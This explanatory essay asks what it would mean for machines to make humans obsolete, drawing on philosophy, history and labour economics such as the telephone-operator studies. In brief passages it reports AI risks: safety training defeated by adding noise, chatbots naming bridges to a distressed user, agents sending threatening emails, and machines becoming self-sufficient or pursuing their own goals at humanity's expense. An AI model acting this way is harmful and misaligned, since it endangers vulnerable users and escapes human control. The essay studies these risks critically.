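# Could advanced machines make humans obsolete, and what would "obsolete" mean?

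## The question and its different meanings

Economists, philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers discuss whether machines could make humans obsolete, but they do not all mean the same thing by "obsolete". The word usually describes tools and skills. A tool is obsolete for a given purpose when it is no longer worth using because something else does the job better or more cheaply. When applied to people, the word can mean anything from the loss of a trade to the end of the species.

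Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" was a job title. Observatories, armies and aircraft laboratories paid people to do long calculations by hand. The trade died out when electronic machines could do the same calculations faster and for less money. But nobody would say that the people became obsolete in the way their trade did. Some found other work, including work on the new machines, and those who never took another job still had families, votes and opinions. Certain employers had only stopped needing one service from them. So saying that machines have made someone obsolete means little unless the speaker also says who needed that person and for what.

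### Five claims

The mildest meaning of "humans become obsolete" is that their skills go out of date. For example, navigators learned to find a ship's position from the stars, but a satellite receiver now does it in a second.

The claim that human labour in general stops paying is much larger than the claim that one trade does. Economic obsolescence here means that human labour in general earns less than it costs to keep a person alive. A healthy adult willing to do any job could not earn enough to buy food, because machines would do every job for less. Outdated skills alone do not lead to this. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the people who did it, but they may move to tasks that machines do badly or that customers prefer a person to do. Wages in general collapse only if those other tasks also run out or stop paying.

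Even if paid work for humans ran out, people could still be in charge. A pensioner or a landlord earns nothing by working but can still vote, sue and sit on a board, so showing that people are not needed to make decisions requires a separate argument. They would not be needed, for example, in a country whose ministers sign whatever budget an AI system drafts because their own changes always make it worse. If people go on to lose effective influence over the decisions that shape their future, that is disempowerment, which can happen without anyone being harmed.

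Machines that made all the decisions might still depend on people for everything else, much as a king depends on farmers. To be self-sufficient, they would need mines, chip factories, power stations and repair shops that could run and replace themselves for centuries without engineers. Whether machines could do without people is therefore largely a question about physical industry, and clever software in a data centre is not enough to show that they could.

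Finally, humans might die out, for instance because machines had covered all the farmland with solar panels. Being able to survive without humans would not give machines a reason to cause human extinction, just as people could manage without giraffes but generally prefer to keep them. Humans could also die out without any of the other claims being true. An engineered plague could kill everyone while every job, decision and machine still depended on people.

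### How the claims came to share a word

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand, sent the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* to a Christchurch newspaper. He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life that evolves as plants and animals do, with usefulness to people in the place of natural selection. He wrote that watches might one day replace the bulky clocks from which they descend, and that clocks would then "become extinct like the earlier saurians". An obsolete type of clock dies out because people stop making it, but people can go on having children whether or not anyone has a use for them. Butler does not address this difference. He asks what creature will succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answers that people are building it.

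He predicted that people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off than in their "present wild state". He expected neither unemployment nor extinction, because machines would need people to feed them, mend them and build their successors, at least until machines developed reproductive organs of a sort that he thought people could hardly yet conceive. He even saw the demand for labour growing, with more men every day "bound down as slaves to tend them". In the letter, people lose control but keep their jobs, which is a good reason not to read the five claims as stages that must come in order.

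It is hard to say how seriously to take all this. One footnote describes a vestigial organ on a tobacco pipe, and Butler ends the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that if readers object that such a war is impossible, their objection only proves that their servitude has already begun.

The word "obsolescence" entered the discussion through translations of the German-born philosopher Günther Anders. His main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, came out in two volumes, in 1956 and 1980. Müller and Mellor (2019), in *Utopia Inverted*, translate the title as *The Obsolescence of Human Beings*, while Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, prefers *The Antiquatedness of the Human Being*. The University of Minnesota Press chose *The Obsolescence of the Human* for Christopher John Müller's translation of the first volume,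 dated December 2025. The publisher describes this translation as the first in English, in text included in Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025). "Antiquated" is closer to the German and suits the argument better, because an antiquated thing has fallen behind whether or not anything has replaced it.

Anders thought of obsolescence as falling behind. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) explains that he saw a "Promethean gap", named after the Titan who gave fire to humankind in Greek myth, between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. His main example was the hydrogen bomb, which people could build without being able to picture what it would do. They could also kill hundreds of thousands of people without being able to mourn them. He also described a "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel when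 they compare their bodies with machines and wish they could keep up. He did fear extinction, but by nuclear war, which threatens people however useful they are.

Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects that Anders blamed technology as such rather than capitalism. Explaining the problem as a failing that all humans share leaves out competition and profit, and also who resists and who gains. Anders had already argued that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. His argument works for the bomb but much less well for a factory robot, which may enrich its owner and put a worker out of a job.

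Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect that the others feared. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to match human intelligence within forty years. He based the estimate on a comparison with the retina, set out in *After Life* (Moravec, 1989). The retina does work that would take a computer about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach the figure in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The estimate covers only hardware, and Moravec granted that the software would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from robotics.

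Moravec wrote that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He was using the language of unemployment to describe a world from which the human race has been "swept away". He called this future "not oblivion" because he thought people could be part of it. In the article, a robot surgeon scans a patient's brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a computer simulation, and finally connects the simulation to a new machine body while the old one dies. If everybody had the operation, no living member of *Homo sapiens* would remain, which is extinction under the definition used here. Moravec saw the operation as the way for humans to become "full, unfettered players" in a game that would otherwise leave them behind. Whether he was right depends on whether the program is still the patient, which measurements of computing power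 cannot settle.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave the worry its best-known title in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Karin (2000), replying as director of an American supercomputing partnership, summarized it as the fear that humanity might have no future at all, given the destructive possibilities of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Of these three technologies, the title fits only robotics. Joy's concern about the other two was that a single person might one day release an engineered virus, whereas nuclear weapons had required governments, rare materials and a great deal of money. Such a virus would not make anybody unnecessary, and Joy's remedy, that scientists give up the most dangerous research, addresses weapons more than redundancy.

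### The machines in question

Automation means having a machine carry out a task with little or no human control. In *Are AI Machines Making Humans Obsolete?*, Scheutz (2025) begins with the cranes of Mesopotamia, which only added to their operators' strength. Later machines had simple control systems and could repeat one task without an operator, and today robots move shelves around a warehouse on their own. Scheutz calls the automated machines "self-sufficient" because nobody has to steer them, and later applies the same idea to AI that needs no human help with its development, programming or operation. These two senses differ greatly, since a welding robot that nobody steers still needs somebody to supply its electricity and replace its worn joints.

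Artificial intelligence means computer systems that do tasks that require thought from people, such as translating, diagnosing an illness or writing a program. Much automation, such as a thermostat, involves no AI. Generative AI, the kind behind today's chatbots, learns patterns from enormous collections of text, images or code and produces new material of the same kind.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) defines several grades of AI. Narrow AI handles particular tasks, often better than people do, but cannot switch to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many writers call human-level AI, can carry out any cognitive task that a human can. Superintelligence far exceeds the best human brains in virtually every domain. The paper reserves the term "ultraintelligence" for a machine that surpasses all human intelligence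 and can also improve its own design. The term comes from the mathematician Irving J. Good, who argued in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the definitions suggest. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane class generative AI as narrow, although a single chatbot is versatile enough to write code, draft letters and answer medical questions. Scheutz found in 2025 that generative systems had passed human performance in many specialised fields without reaching it across the board, whereas the term "human-level" implies an even rise towards a single threshold. The definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet it without being able to lay a brick. Such a machine might undercut office wages well before it could maintain the power station that supplies it.

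### Two papers that ask the question

Both papers mention obsolescence in their titles, but neither defines it. Two papers are too few to represent the whole literature, but they show how easily a discussion of obsolescence can shift to another subject.

Scheutz, who works at Tufts University, mentions jobs briefly and spends far longer on dangers that could exist even if people remained as necessary as ever. He discusses the energy and water that data centres use, and mental health chatbots that named tall bridges to a user who had just lost a job. He also worries about software agents that might send threatening emails, and about safety training that is easy to defeat. In his group's experiments, adding a little random noise to a model's artificial neurons made it up to 30 percent more likely to produce prohibited output.

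His remedies reflect the same concern. He would keep fiction, which depicts liars and cheats, out of the training data, keep generative AI off robots, and look for new designs that are cheaper to run and have provable guarantees. Leaving out fiction might make a model less deceitful, but it would not protect a bookkeeper's wages, and a cheaper, more dependable machine would be a stronger competitor for the bookkeeper's work.

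Scheutz addresses his title most directly in a passage on evolution. He argues that AI systems will live in symbiosis with people for as long as they must, and will stop needing human support once they can produce more models and the physical equipment to run them. Butler set the same condition 162 years earlier, in terms of reproductive organs. Scheutz judges that machines have "certainly not yet" become self-sufficient, and he leaves open what would follow if they did, since they might preserve people as people preserve animal species at their mercy.

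El Louadi and Ben Romdhane say in their first sentence that their subject is existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity does not survive. In their conclusion, they write that the last human invention may render "all others obsolete", where "others" refers to inventions, not people. In the same conclusion they expect "gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction", in which a more rational form of intelligence replaces people without violence. They also describe an extinction in which a machine pursuing its own goals treats humanity as a negligible variable. Evidence for one of these futures need not be evidence for the other. They also invoke Anders, citing a 2016 English translation that is hard to reconcile with the publisher's description of the 2025 edition as the first.

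Their most specific argument is numerical. A machine with the equivalent of an IQ above 1000, they write, would have a million times human problem-solving ability, so humans would supply 0.0001 percent of the total and become "computationally irrelevant". That percentage compares one person with one machine. If abilities simply added up, eight billion people would have eight thousand times the machine's ability. An IQ of 1000 is also meaningless, because the scale ranks people against other people. And supplying only a tiny share of the world's computing doesn't show that people are no longer needed, since their share has been tiny since about the time machines replaced people who calculated for a living.

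## When a tool or a skill is obsolete

A slide rule multiplies as accurately today as it did in 1960. Engineers stopped using it because pocket calculators became cheap, showed more digits and kept track of the decimal point. Whether a tool is obsolete therefore depends on more than the tool itself. A tool or skill is obsolete for a purpose when it was once worth using, but an alternative now meets the expected standard better or more cheaply in the conditions where people have to do the job.

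For the slide rule, the purpose is to multiply numbers, the standard is the number of digits an engineer's colleagues expect, the rival is the calculator, and the surroundings include shops that sell batteries. On a long expedition with no way to recharge a calculator, the slide rule might be worth packing again. If the purpose is to teach children how logarithms work, the calculator may never have been a rival.

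It is easy to forget that whether a skill is obsolete depends partly on its surroundings. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, which cites National Public Radio, the automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable riding in one. The machine could do the operator's work throughout that time, but a landlord whose tenants would not ride alone still needed an operator, so the skill was worth paying for.

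### Why cost matters as well as quality

A tool can replace a better one if it does the job well enough. Most people buy suits off the rack, even though tailored suits usually fit better, because the fit is good enough and the price is far lower. An improved tool can also fail to make an older one obsolete if users don't need the improvement. A calculator accurate to thirty digits doesn't make one accurate to ten obsolete for adding up a shopping bill, because the shopper has no use for the extra digits.

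Which costs matter depends on who is choosing. Suppose a baker's old oven costs £3,000 a year in gas and repairs. A new one would cost £1,500 a year to run and another £2,000 a year to pay off, so the baker keeps the old one. Somebody opening a new bakery has to pay for an oven either way and buys the modern type. The old design is obsolete for buyers but still worth using for people who already own one. Skills are similar, except that the initial investment is years of training instead of a purchase price. An experienced worker may sensibly keep using a skill that no beginner should spend years learning.

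Costs also vary from place to place, so a telephone operator's skill could be too expensive to use in a large city and still be the cheapest way to connect a call in a small town. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, explain that this became expensive as networks grew, because each new subscriber could be connected to every existing one. With 100 subscribers there are 4,950 possible connections, and with 10,000, roughly the most that one exchange served, there are almost 50 million. Operators had to learn more positions on the board, and calls had to pass through more operators. A city's population predicted whether it would get mechanical switching before 1940 far better than its incomes, schooling or operators' union activity did.

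### Two philosophers and some hard cases

Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines obsolescence as "the state of no longer being useful or used". He measures usefulness against goals or standards, and always by comparison with the alternatives. He identifies three causes of obsolescence in people. Their capacities can decline through accident, illness or old age, their rivals can improve, or standards and goals can change, as they have for a Catholic priest in a country where the Church is losing influence.

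Danaher's example of better rivals is the electronic machines that replaced human computers. These people could do arithmetic as well as ever, but the machines had raised the standard, and nobody had a reason to train successors. The machines were both the better rival and the reason the standard changed, so the two causes overlap here. Danaher accepts that causes can combine.

Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, uses a narrower idea. He worries that if gene editing let parents buy better enhancements every year, a child conceived in 2030 would be out of date by 2035. He starts from a dictionary definition, "no longer produced or used: out of date", and argues that a thing can become obsolete only if people make or use it and things of its kind are improving towards some goal. He accepts that skills can go out of date in this way. But people can retrain, and somebody with one outdated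 skill remains up to date in the rest of life, whereas an edited child could not replace old genes with new ones.

The two definitions give the same result for Danaher's example of a thirty-year-old computer that still works. Its word processor and calculator still run, but it may be unable to connect to the internet, and it is open to viruses that newer machines can resist, so it is obsolete for online banking. A novelist who wants to type without distractions might reasonably keep it, so whether the computer is obsolete depends on the purpose.

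Danaher and Sparrow disagree about whether a retired athlete is obsolete. A sprinter who can no longer reach the qualifying time has lost capacity, which Danaher counts as a form of obsolescence. He knows that many readers will find this offensive and asks them not to take the word as an insult. Sparrow excludes ageing because it is natural and happens to everybody. His conclusion seems right but his reason seems weak, since rust is also natural and affects every steel car, and a rusted car is still worn out rather than obsolete. A better reason is that the younger sprinter who takes the place on the team runs in the same way with the same sort of legs, so no new means has replaced the old one.

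Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards, and the older straddle technique then died out at the top of the sport. Unlike the sprinter, whose body had worn out, athletes who had spent years perfecting the straddle were as fit as before, but their skill had become obsolete.

It is hard to say whether candles are obsolete unless the definition includes a purpose and surroundings. Factories still produce candles and people still use them, so by the dictionary's wording they are not obsolete. But hardly anybody with mains electricity lights a kitchen with them, so they are obsolete for that purpose while the power is on. They are still useful in the same kitchen during a power cut. On a birthday cake, an electric lamp is no substitute for a candle, because people want a flame to blow out.

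Danaher would also call a tool that never worked obsolete. He calls this being obsolete "simpliciter", meaning without ever having become so. For Sparrow, obsolete genes would once have been desirable, and tools should likewise count as obsolete only if they were once useful. A perpetual-motion machine has always been useless, so it should not be called obsolete. Similarly, nobody ever multiplied a million pairs of numbers in a second by hand, so a machine that does it has not made anybody obsolete at that task. Many impressive feats of computing are like this and should not count as evidence that people have lost a role.

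### What obsolete things are not

A broken tool no longer meets the standard, and a repair would make it worth using again. An obsolete tool would still be obsolete after a repair. An old-fashioned thing no longer suits people's taste. Sparrow says cultural change makes things "old fashioned", and Danaher's priest seems to be an example, since fewer people want what the priest offers, even if no rival offers it better or more cheaply.

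Workers can be displaced long after their skills become obsolete. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute such gaps partly to chance, because regional managers made the decisions and sometimes mechanised similar cities at different times for unrelated reasons. If dial service would have suited Lowell as well as it suited Lawrence, Lowell's operators kept steady jobs for perhaps fourteen years after their skill became obsolete. Workers can also be displaced when their skills are not obsolete. Danaher uses "perceived obsolescence" for cases in which, for example, employers wrongly assume that older people cannot do work that they can do well.

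Being second best is much more common than being obsolete. The second-best surgeon in a city still has patients because the best one can only operate on so many people in a week. To make the other surgeons obsolete, a rival would need enough capacity to treat everyone, at a price that patients or their insurers would pay. Human experts have never had that capacity, but software has it more often because an extra copy costs very little, apart from the computers needed to run it.

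### What happened to the telephone operators

Danaher asks whether society found other work for the human computers but does not answer. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that question for telephone operators in unusual detail. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next twenty years, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), then the country's largest employer, mechanised exchanges serving more than half of the national network. Callers got telephones with rotary dials, and each turn of the dial moved switching equipment at the exchange.

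Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates when cities switched to dial telephones from AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. They focused on about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, where all telephones usually switched at once. Of these cities, 261 had switched by 1940. They compared census records from before and after each switch with records from cities that had not switched. When a city switched to dial, the number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Operator jobs had made up about 2 percent of employment among young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly recruited.

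The economists had to follow individual women from one census to the next to find out what happened to those who were already operators. This is difficult when women change their surnames at marriage, so they used family trees that members of the public had built on a genealogy website. They compared operators in cities that changed over with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

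Ten years later, operators whose cities had switched to dial were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those whose cities had not. Most women left the job within a decade anyway, so this drop amounted to roughly a third of those who would have stayed. Women who had been over 25 did worst, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job at all. Those still working were in occupations whose typical pay was 5 to 6 percent lower. That figure is based on what women in each occupation earned in 1940, so it does not show whether a woman earned less than others in the same job.

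Feigenbaum and Gross also describe a government survey from the time, which covered 78 women who had lost operator jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the women who found work had first been unemployed and ended up earning less.

Young women who entered the labour market after the changeover did much better. The best estimate is no change in their employment rate, which was about 40 percent. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists or secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8. The typical pay of their occupations fell by around 1 percent. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed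 secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone exchanges no longer hired.

The finding of no lost employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs would have employed only about 0.7% of all young women in these cities. The employment figures alone therefore cannot quite rule out that none of the lost jobs were replaced, but the growth in typing and waitressing makes that unlikely. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers needed fewer additional young women.

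So the same machine did lasting harm to some of the women who had the skill, but little to those who had never learned it. Danaher expects the harm from obsolescence to depend on how fast the change comes, how easily the person can retrain and how readily society finds other uses for people. A 35-year-old woman who had worked a switchboard for fifteen years had little time to adjust and much to lose, while a younger woman who had never learned the job could take a typing course instead.

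### Skills that lose value within a career

Operators' skill stopped being useful on a particular day. In most jobs, skills go out of date more gradually. Deming and Noray (2020) measured how quickly in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, using almost 23 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 that mentioned about 15,000 skills. They counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had disappeared by 2019 or become no more than a fifth as common. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had been absent or twenty times rarer in 2007.

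When the same employer advertised the same occupation in the same city in both 2007 and 2019, about 29 percent of the 2019 advertisements asked for at least one new skill. In computing and mathematical jobs, the figure was 47 percent. About 16 percent of the 2007 advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as building web pages in Adobe Flash. Advertisements for teaching jobs changed very little. Advertisements are an imperfect guide because employers may stop listing a skill they take for granted, but this is less of a problem for named software like Flash.

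Deming and Noray use a small model to explain what this does to pay. A worker's earnings in year t are

w × [H + (t − 1)a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where w is the rate of pay in the career, H is what the worker learned at school, a is what the worker learns each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose that H is 10, a is 1 and w is 1. If no tasks change, earnings double from 10 to 20 after ten years. If 5 percent of tasks are new each year, the same worker learns just as much but earns only about 12, because so much of the learning concerned tasks that no longer exist. The model leaves out promotion and differences in training, which also affect pay.

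American survey data from 2009 to 2017 show the pattern that the model predicts. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 percent more by the age of 50. For business graduates, the advantage fell from around 38 percent to 20. Losing a quarter or a half of the premium over 26 years is a real loss, but these graduates were still better paid than most others at 50. The survey compares people of different ages rather than following the same people, so some of the gap may reflect what older graduates studied decades ago. However, Deming and Noray find the same basic pattern in several other sets of data.

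Many people whose skills are becoming obsolete move to another field. Deming and Noray found that people with higher scores on an aptitude test were more likely than others to work in science and technology at 24, but no more likely to do so by 40. Fast learners gain most in careers where what they learn stays useful. Others stay in the field and learn the next tool. Deming and Noray cite research which found that demand for Flash skills quickly disappeared after Apple announced that it would no longer support Flash. The programmers' wages did not suffer because they picked up other technical skills.

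The evidence on AI is much less settled. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) argue that AI could be as disruptive as steam power or electricity, but that it was probably too early to assess its full impact, because those technologies took decades to change the labour market. They also report that the share of Americans working in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had grown by more than half since 2010, mainly because of software and computing jobs. Deming and Noray found that skills changed fastest in these jobs. Until at least 2024, employers wanted more and more programmers, even as they lost interest in many of the specific skills programmers had learned.

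### How often automation abolishes a whole occupation

In an earlier working version of their paper, Feigenbaum and Gross contrast the harm to existing operators with more reassuring work by James Bessen of Boston University. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 United States census still existed in 2010. Many had disappeared, but he could attribute only the loss of elevator operators largely to automation. Boarding-house keepers disappeared because fewer people wanted their services, and telegraph operators because people stopped sending telegrams. Bessen classes the loss of telegraph operators as technological obsolescence rather than automation, since no machine took over their work.

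This count understates how often skills became obsolete. A telegraph operator's command of Morse code lost its value because the telephone and later technologies carried messages better, so it became obsolete in the sense defined above. Fox News puts the number of technologically obsolete occupations at five, with another 32 lost to falling demand. Adding the elevator operators makes six out of 271, still only about 2 percent in sixty years. But an occupation can stay in the census long after most of its jobs have gone. Telephone operators are counted as survivors because some remained in 2010, so the count misses the women in the previous study.

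Bessen attributes the low number to machines usually taking over only some of an occupation's tasks. Desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out their own pages instead of sending them to a typesetter, so there were fewer typesetters and more designers. He also found wider pay gaps within occupations that used computers more, so people could keep the same job title and still fall behind. The gaps may exist because the new skills were costly to learn and only some workers acquired them.

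Predictions of complete automation had a poor record when he wrote. In 2013, he notes, one group of researchers judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers. Three years later, none had been completely automated. But three years is a short time to judge by, since passengers took fifty years to accept the automatic elevator.

### When a machine can do every task

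Bessen stresses the difference between automating most of a job and automating all of it. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs increased because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. The amount of human work in a trade is the quantity produced multiplied by the human labour in each unit. A fiftyfold rise in output can therefore make up for a 98 percent cut in labour per yard, but no rise in output can make up for a 100 percent cut. An occupation can grow until it is 98 percent automated and disappear when the rest is automated, so past growth is weak evidence about the effect of full automation.

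The evidence about where people went next has the same limitation, because none of the studies observed a machine that could do both the old job and the next one. Women who could not become operators became typists because no machine in 1930 could turn a rough draft of a letter into a clean page, and Flash programmers learned other tools that still needed a programmer. If machines could do every task to the required standard at lower cost, workers would have no task to move to where they could still compete. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that automatic telephone switching affected a smaller share of employment than AI could, although they also think operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today would.

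A machine that can do a task makes a person's skill obsolete only if it is also cheap enough, available in sufficient numbers, and suited to its surroundings. Small towns kept their switchboards for decades after large cities had given them up, and landlords paid elevator operators for half a century after they could have done without them. A machine able to do every task would meet the same obstacles, at least at first, and to different degrees in different trades. It might never compete with people for some purposes, if the customer wants a person to do the work.

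## Whether a person can be obsolete

When AT&T installed dial equipment in a city, the operators' skill became obsolete there. Several philosophers think it is a mistake to say that the operators themselves became obsolete, but some of them worry that people will think this way anyway and treat each other as if they could be obsolete.

### The argument from purposes

These philosophers argue that only something that exists for a purpose can be obsolete. A slide rule is made for calculating, so it becomes obsolete once nobody wants to calculate with one. People choose and change their own purposes, but they do not exist for a purpose in this way. If no exchange will hire a telephone operator, her skill and her role can be obsolete, but she cannot be, because she never existed for any purpose.

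In their reply to Sparrow's article on gene editing, Riddle and Butler accept that particular aspects of a person may be obsolete relative to somebody's outside purposes. But they think it makes no sense to call the individual obsolete, because "the relevant teleological background is lacking", meaning that the whole person never had a function to lose. Savulescu quotes this passage with approval in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*.

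*Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) reaches the same conclusion without philosophical argument. Scaruffi writes that machines have replaced jobs, but people are not jobs. He lists activities such as writing novels, composing music, hiking and dining out, and asks which of these activities machines are making obsolete by doing them better. There is little reason to build a machine to ride the Tour de France, because spectators enjoy watching humans struggle up mountain roads. Composing music is a less clear case, because an advertiser who needs a ten-second tune may not care whether a person wrote it. The composer would then lose a trade, but Scaruffi thinks that is all anyone can lose to a machine.

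The argument goes back to the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a "kingdom of ends", a community whose members treat one another as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Everything in this community has either a price, meaning that something equivalent could replace it, or a dignity, meaning that it is above all price and has no equivalent. A baker who replaces an oven with one that bakes just as well has lost nothing, but nobody would say the same of a father who lost his daughter and was offered an equally clever girl.

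Only things with a price can become obsolete, because only they have equivalents that might be cheaper. Kant put skill and diligence at work among the things with a market price. He reserved dignity for morality, and for human beings so far as they are capable of it. A follower of Kant can therefore agree that software might drive the price of bookkeeping down to almost nothing and still deny that this changes any bookkeeper's worth. Kant also objects to treating a person merely as a means, which allows a bus passenger to use the driver to get to work as long as the passenger doesn't treat the driver as nothing more.

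A harder case is a child whose parents did have a purpose in mind. Some couples with a sick child select an embryo whose tissue matches, so that the new baby can donate stem cells. Savulescu says parents can still treat such "savior siblings" as ends. Suppose a drug cures the older child a week before the birth. The parents no longer need a donor, so the role is obsolete, but the baby is not. The purpose belonged to the parents, and the child will have others. If people got their purpose from whoever planned their birth, someone born to inherit a farm would become obsolete when the farm was sold.

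Many religious believers would reject the premise that people are not for anything, since they think God made people to love and serve him. But that purpose gives machines no obvious way to make people obsolete, because a machine cannot give God the love of human beings. The argument's greater weakness is that it concerns what people are worth and what others owe them, not how others will behave. An employer who fully agrees with Kant can still close a factory, and its workers can go hungry despite their dignity.

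### Sparrow's warning about persons and products

Sparrow accepts that obsolescence is "something that happens to things not people", which is why he fears it. He argues that if gene editing gave each year's children better genes than the last, people would come to resemble things that become obsolete.

Every generation so far has been the same kind of creature as its parents. After the first effective genetic enhancement, generations would form a series from worse to better, as telephones do. One child might be given extra intelligence and another a longer life, so calling the children of 2040 better than those of 2035 assumes a common scale for measuring them all. Progress also needs a goal, so calling later children better would imply that human beings have a function. Designers would even have to plan for the genes going out of date, much as manufacturers plan for the working life of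 a car.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas warned that designing children would blur the difference between what is born and what is made. This could happen even if genes did not control a child's character. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* quotes him as saying that "the change would take place in the mind": merely knowing about the design might alter how a person relates to their own body and mind.

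Sparrow thinks other people would make matters worse. Parents who had paid for the best genes available would soon have to admit, by their own standards, that a neighbour's younger child was superior. Employers would compete for each new cohort of adults for a few years and then turn to the next. In an earlier article, *Enhancement and obsolescence*, Sparrow argued that couples would never find the right moment to conceive, because waiting would always get them a better child. He calls his claims about feelings and attitudes speculative, and he gives no overall verdict on whether gene editing would be worth these harms.

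### What the replies leave standing

*Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* (Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2019) summarizes Sparrow's argument in terms of genetic modifications becoming obsolete. Sparrow goes further and says that people would become obsolete. Most of the dispute is about whether his argument justifies that further claim.

Savulescu says a person cannot be obsolete, because genes are not persons. Doctors could edit an embryo and the parents could still treat the resulting child as an end in itself. He points to people with Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that often leaves them 40 or 50 good years before dementia sets in. Their gene is bad for them, but they are not obsolete, and how well their lives go depends partly on how others respond to them. He also doubts that rapid improvement is a reason for alarm, since nobody proposes slowing down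 computing or education to spare people unflattering comparisons. His closing statement that "Aging will make us all obsolete" is not entirely consistent with his claim that an individual as such can never be obsolete.

Sparrow anticipates the objection about genes and replies that people would become like manufactured goods "at the level of type rather than of token". A token is a particular thing, such as someone's car, and its type is the model it belongs to. A 2009 model can be out of date while a particular 2009 car still gets its owner to work. Likewise, an edited child would belong to an outdated type and still have friends, plans and a vote. Sparrow grants that individuals would keep their own ends, so his claim is really that they would come to think of themselves as models.

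Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Genomic Obsolescence*, ask what would make this a moral objection. They grant Sparrow that human beings are ends in themselves and that enhancement would make each generation's genes obsolete, but these claims do not imply that anyone's moral status would change. Sparrow also needs the premise that obsolescence undermines people's status as ends, and whether it does depends on where that status comes from.

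Moral status might come from something inside people, either the human genome or capacities that genes help to produce, such as reason and autonomy. Klincewicz and Frank reply that no sharply defined set of genes marks out the human species, and that improving someone's reason would hardly reduce their moral status. Damage to it would not do so either, since people keep their moral status when illness impairs their ability to reason.

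If moral status instead comes from how people treat one another, Sparrow's case depends on a forecast about behaviour, and Klincewicz and Frank think the best comparisons count against that forecast. Assisted reproduction also looked as if it might turn children into technical projects, but its wide use did not lead anybody to treat the children as products. Sparrow compares obsolescence with ageing, which he says happens to everyone in the same way. Klincewicz and Frank reply that people age differently and that many societies esteem the old.

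The comparison with assisted reproduction is useful but limited. Fertility clinics did not produce visibly better children every year, so the children born through them never had to live alongside improved versions of themselves. Klincewicz and Frank also attack only Sparrow's claim about what people would be, and set aside his claim about how people would understand themselves. Their objection is convincing, but the claim about self-understanding still stands as a prediction. No argument about dignity can refute it, because a person can have full dignity and still feel obsolete.

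According to a notice from Utica University, Riddle and Butler think Sparrow's worry about being seen as outdated closely resembles what disability-rights critics have long said about genetic treatment. They do not find "obsolescence" a useful word for either concern. If people with older genes suffered contempt and lost jobs, they would be victims of prejudice, and calling them obsolete would come close to siding with those who despised them.

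### From gene editing to machines

Sparrow writes about competition between people. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, a commentary on Sparrow's article, Danaher calls the emphasis on genes curious, because robotics and AI are a much more immediate threat and have already taken over work in farming, factories and offices. Some of what Sparrow fears could also happen with machines. A translator who watches each new program outdo the last may begin to see herself as an old model and feel something like the shame that Anders described. Employers can also rank her against a program as easily as against a younger colleague.

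But nobody designed the translator. Her parents did not select her from a range of models, so they have no reason to regret not waiting for a better one, and a program is not a newer version of her. She is also the same type as every other human, so if machines improve, all humans fall behind together, and no generation can look down on the previous one for having worse genes. She can learn another trade, although that helps less if machines can do that one too.

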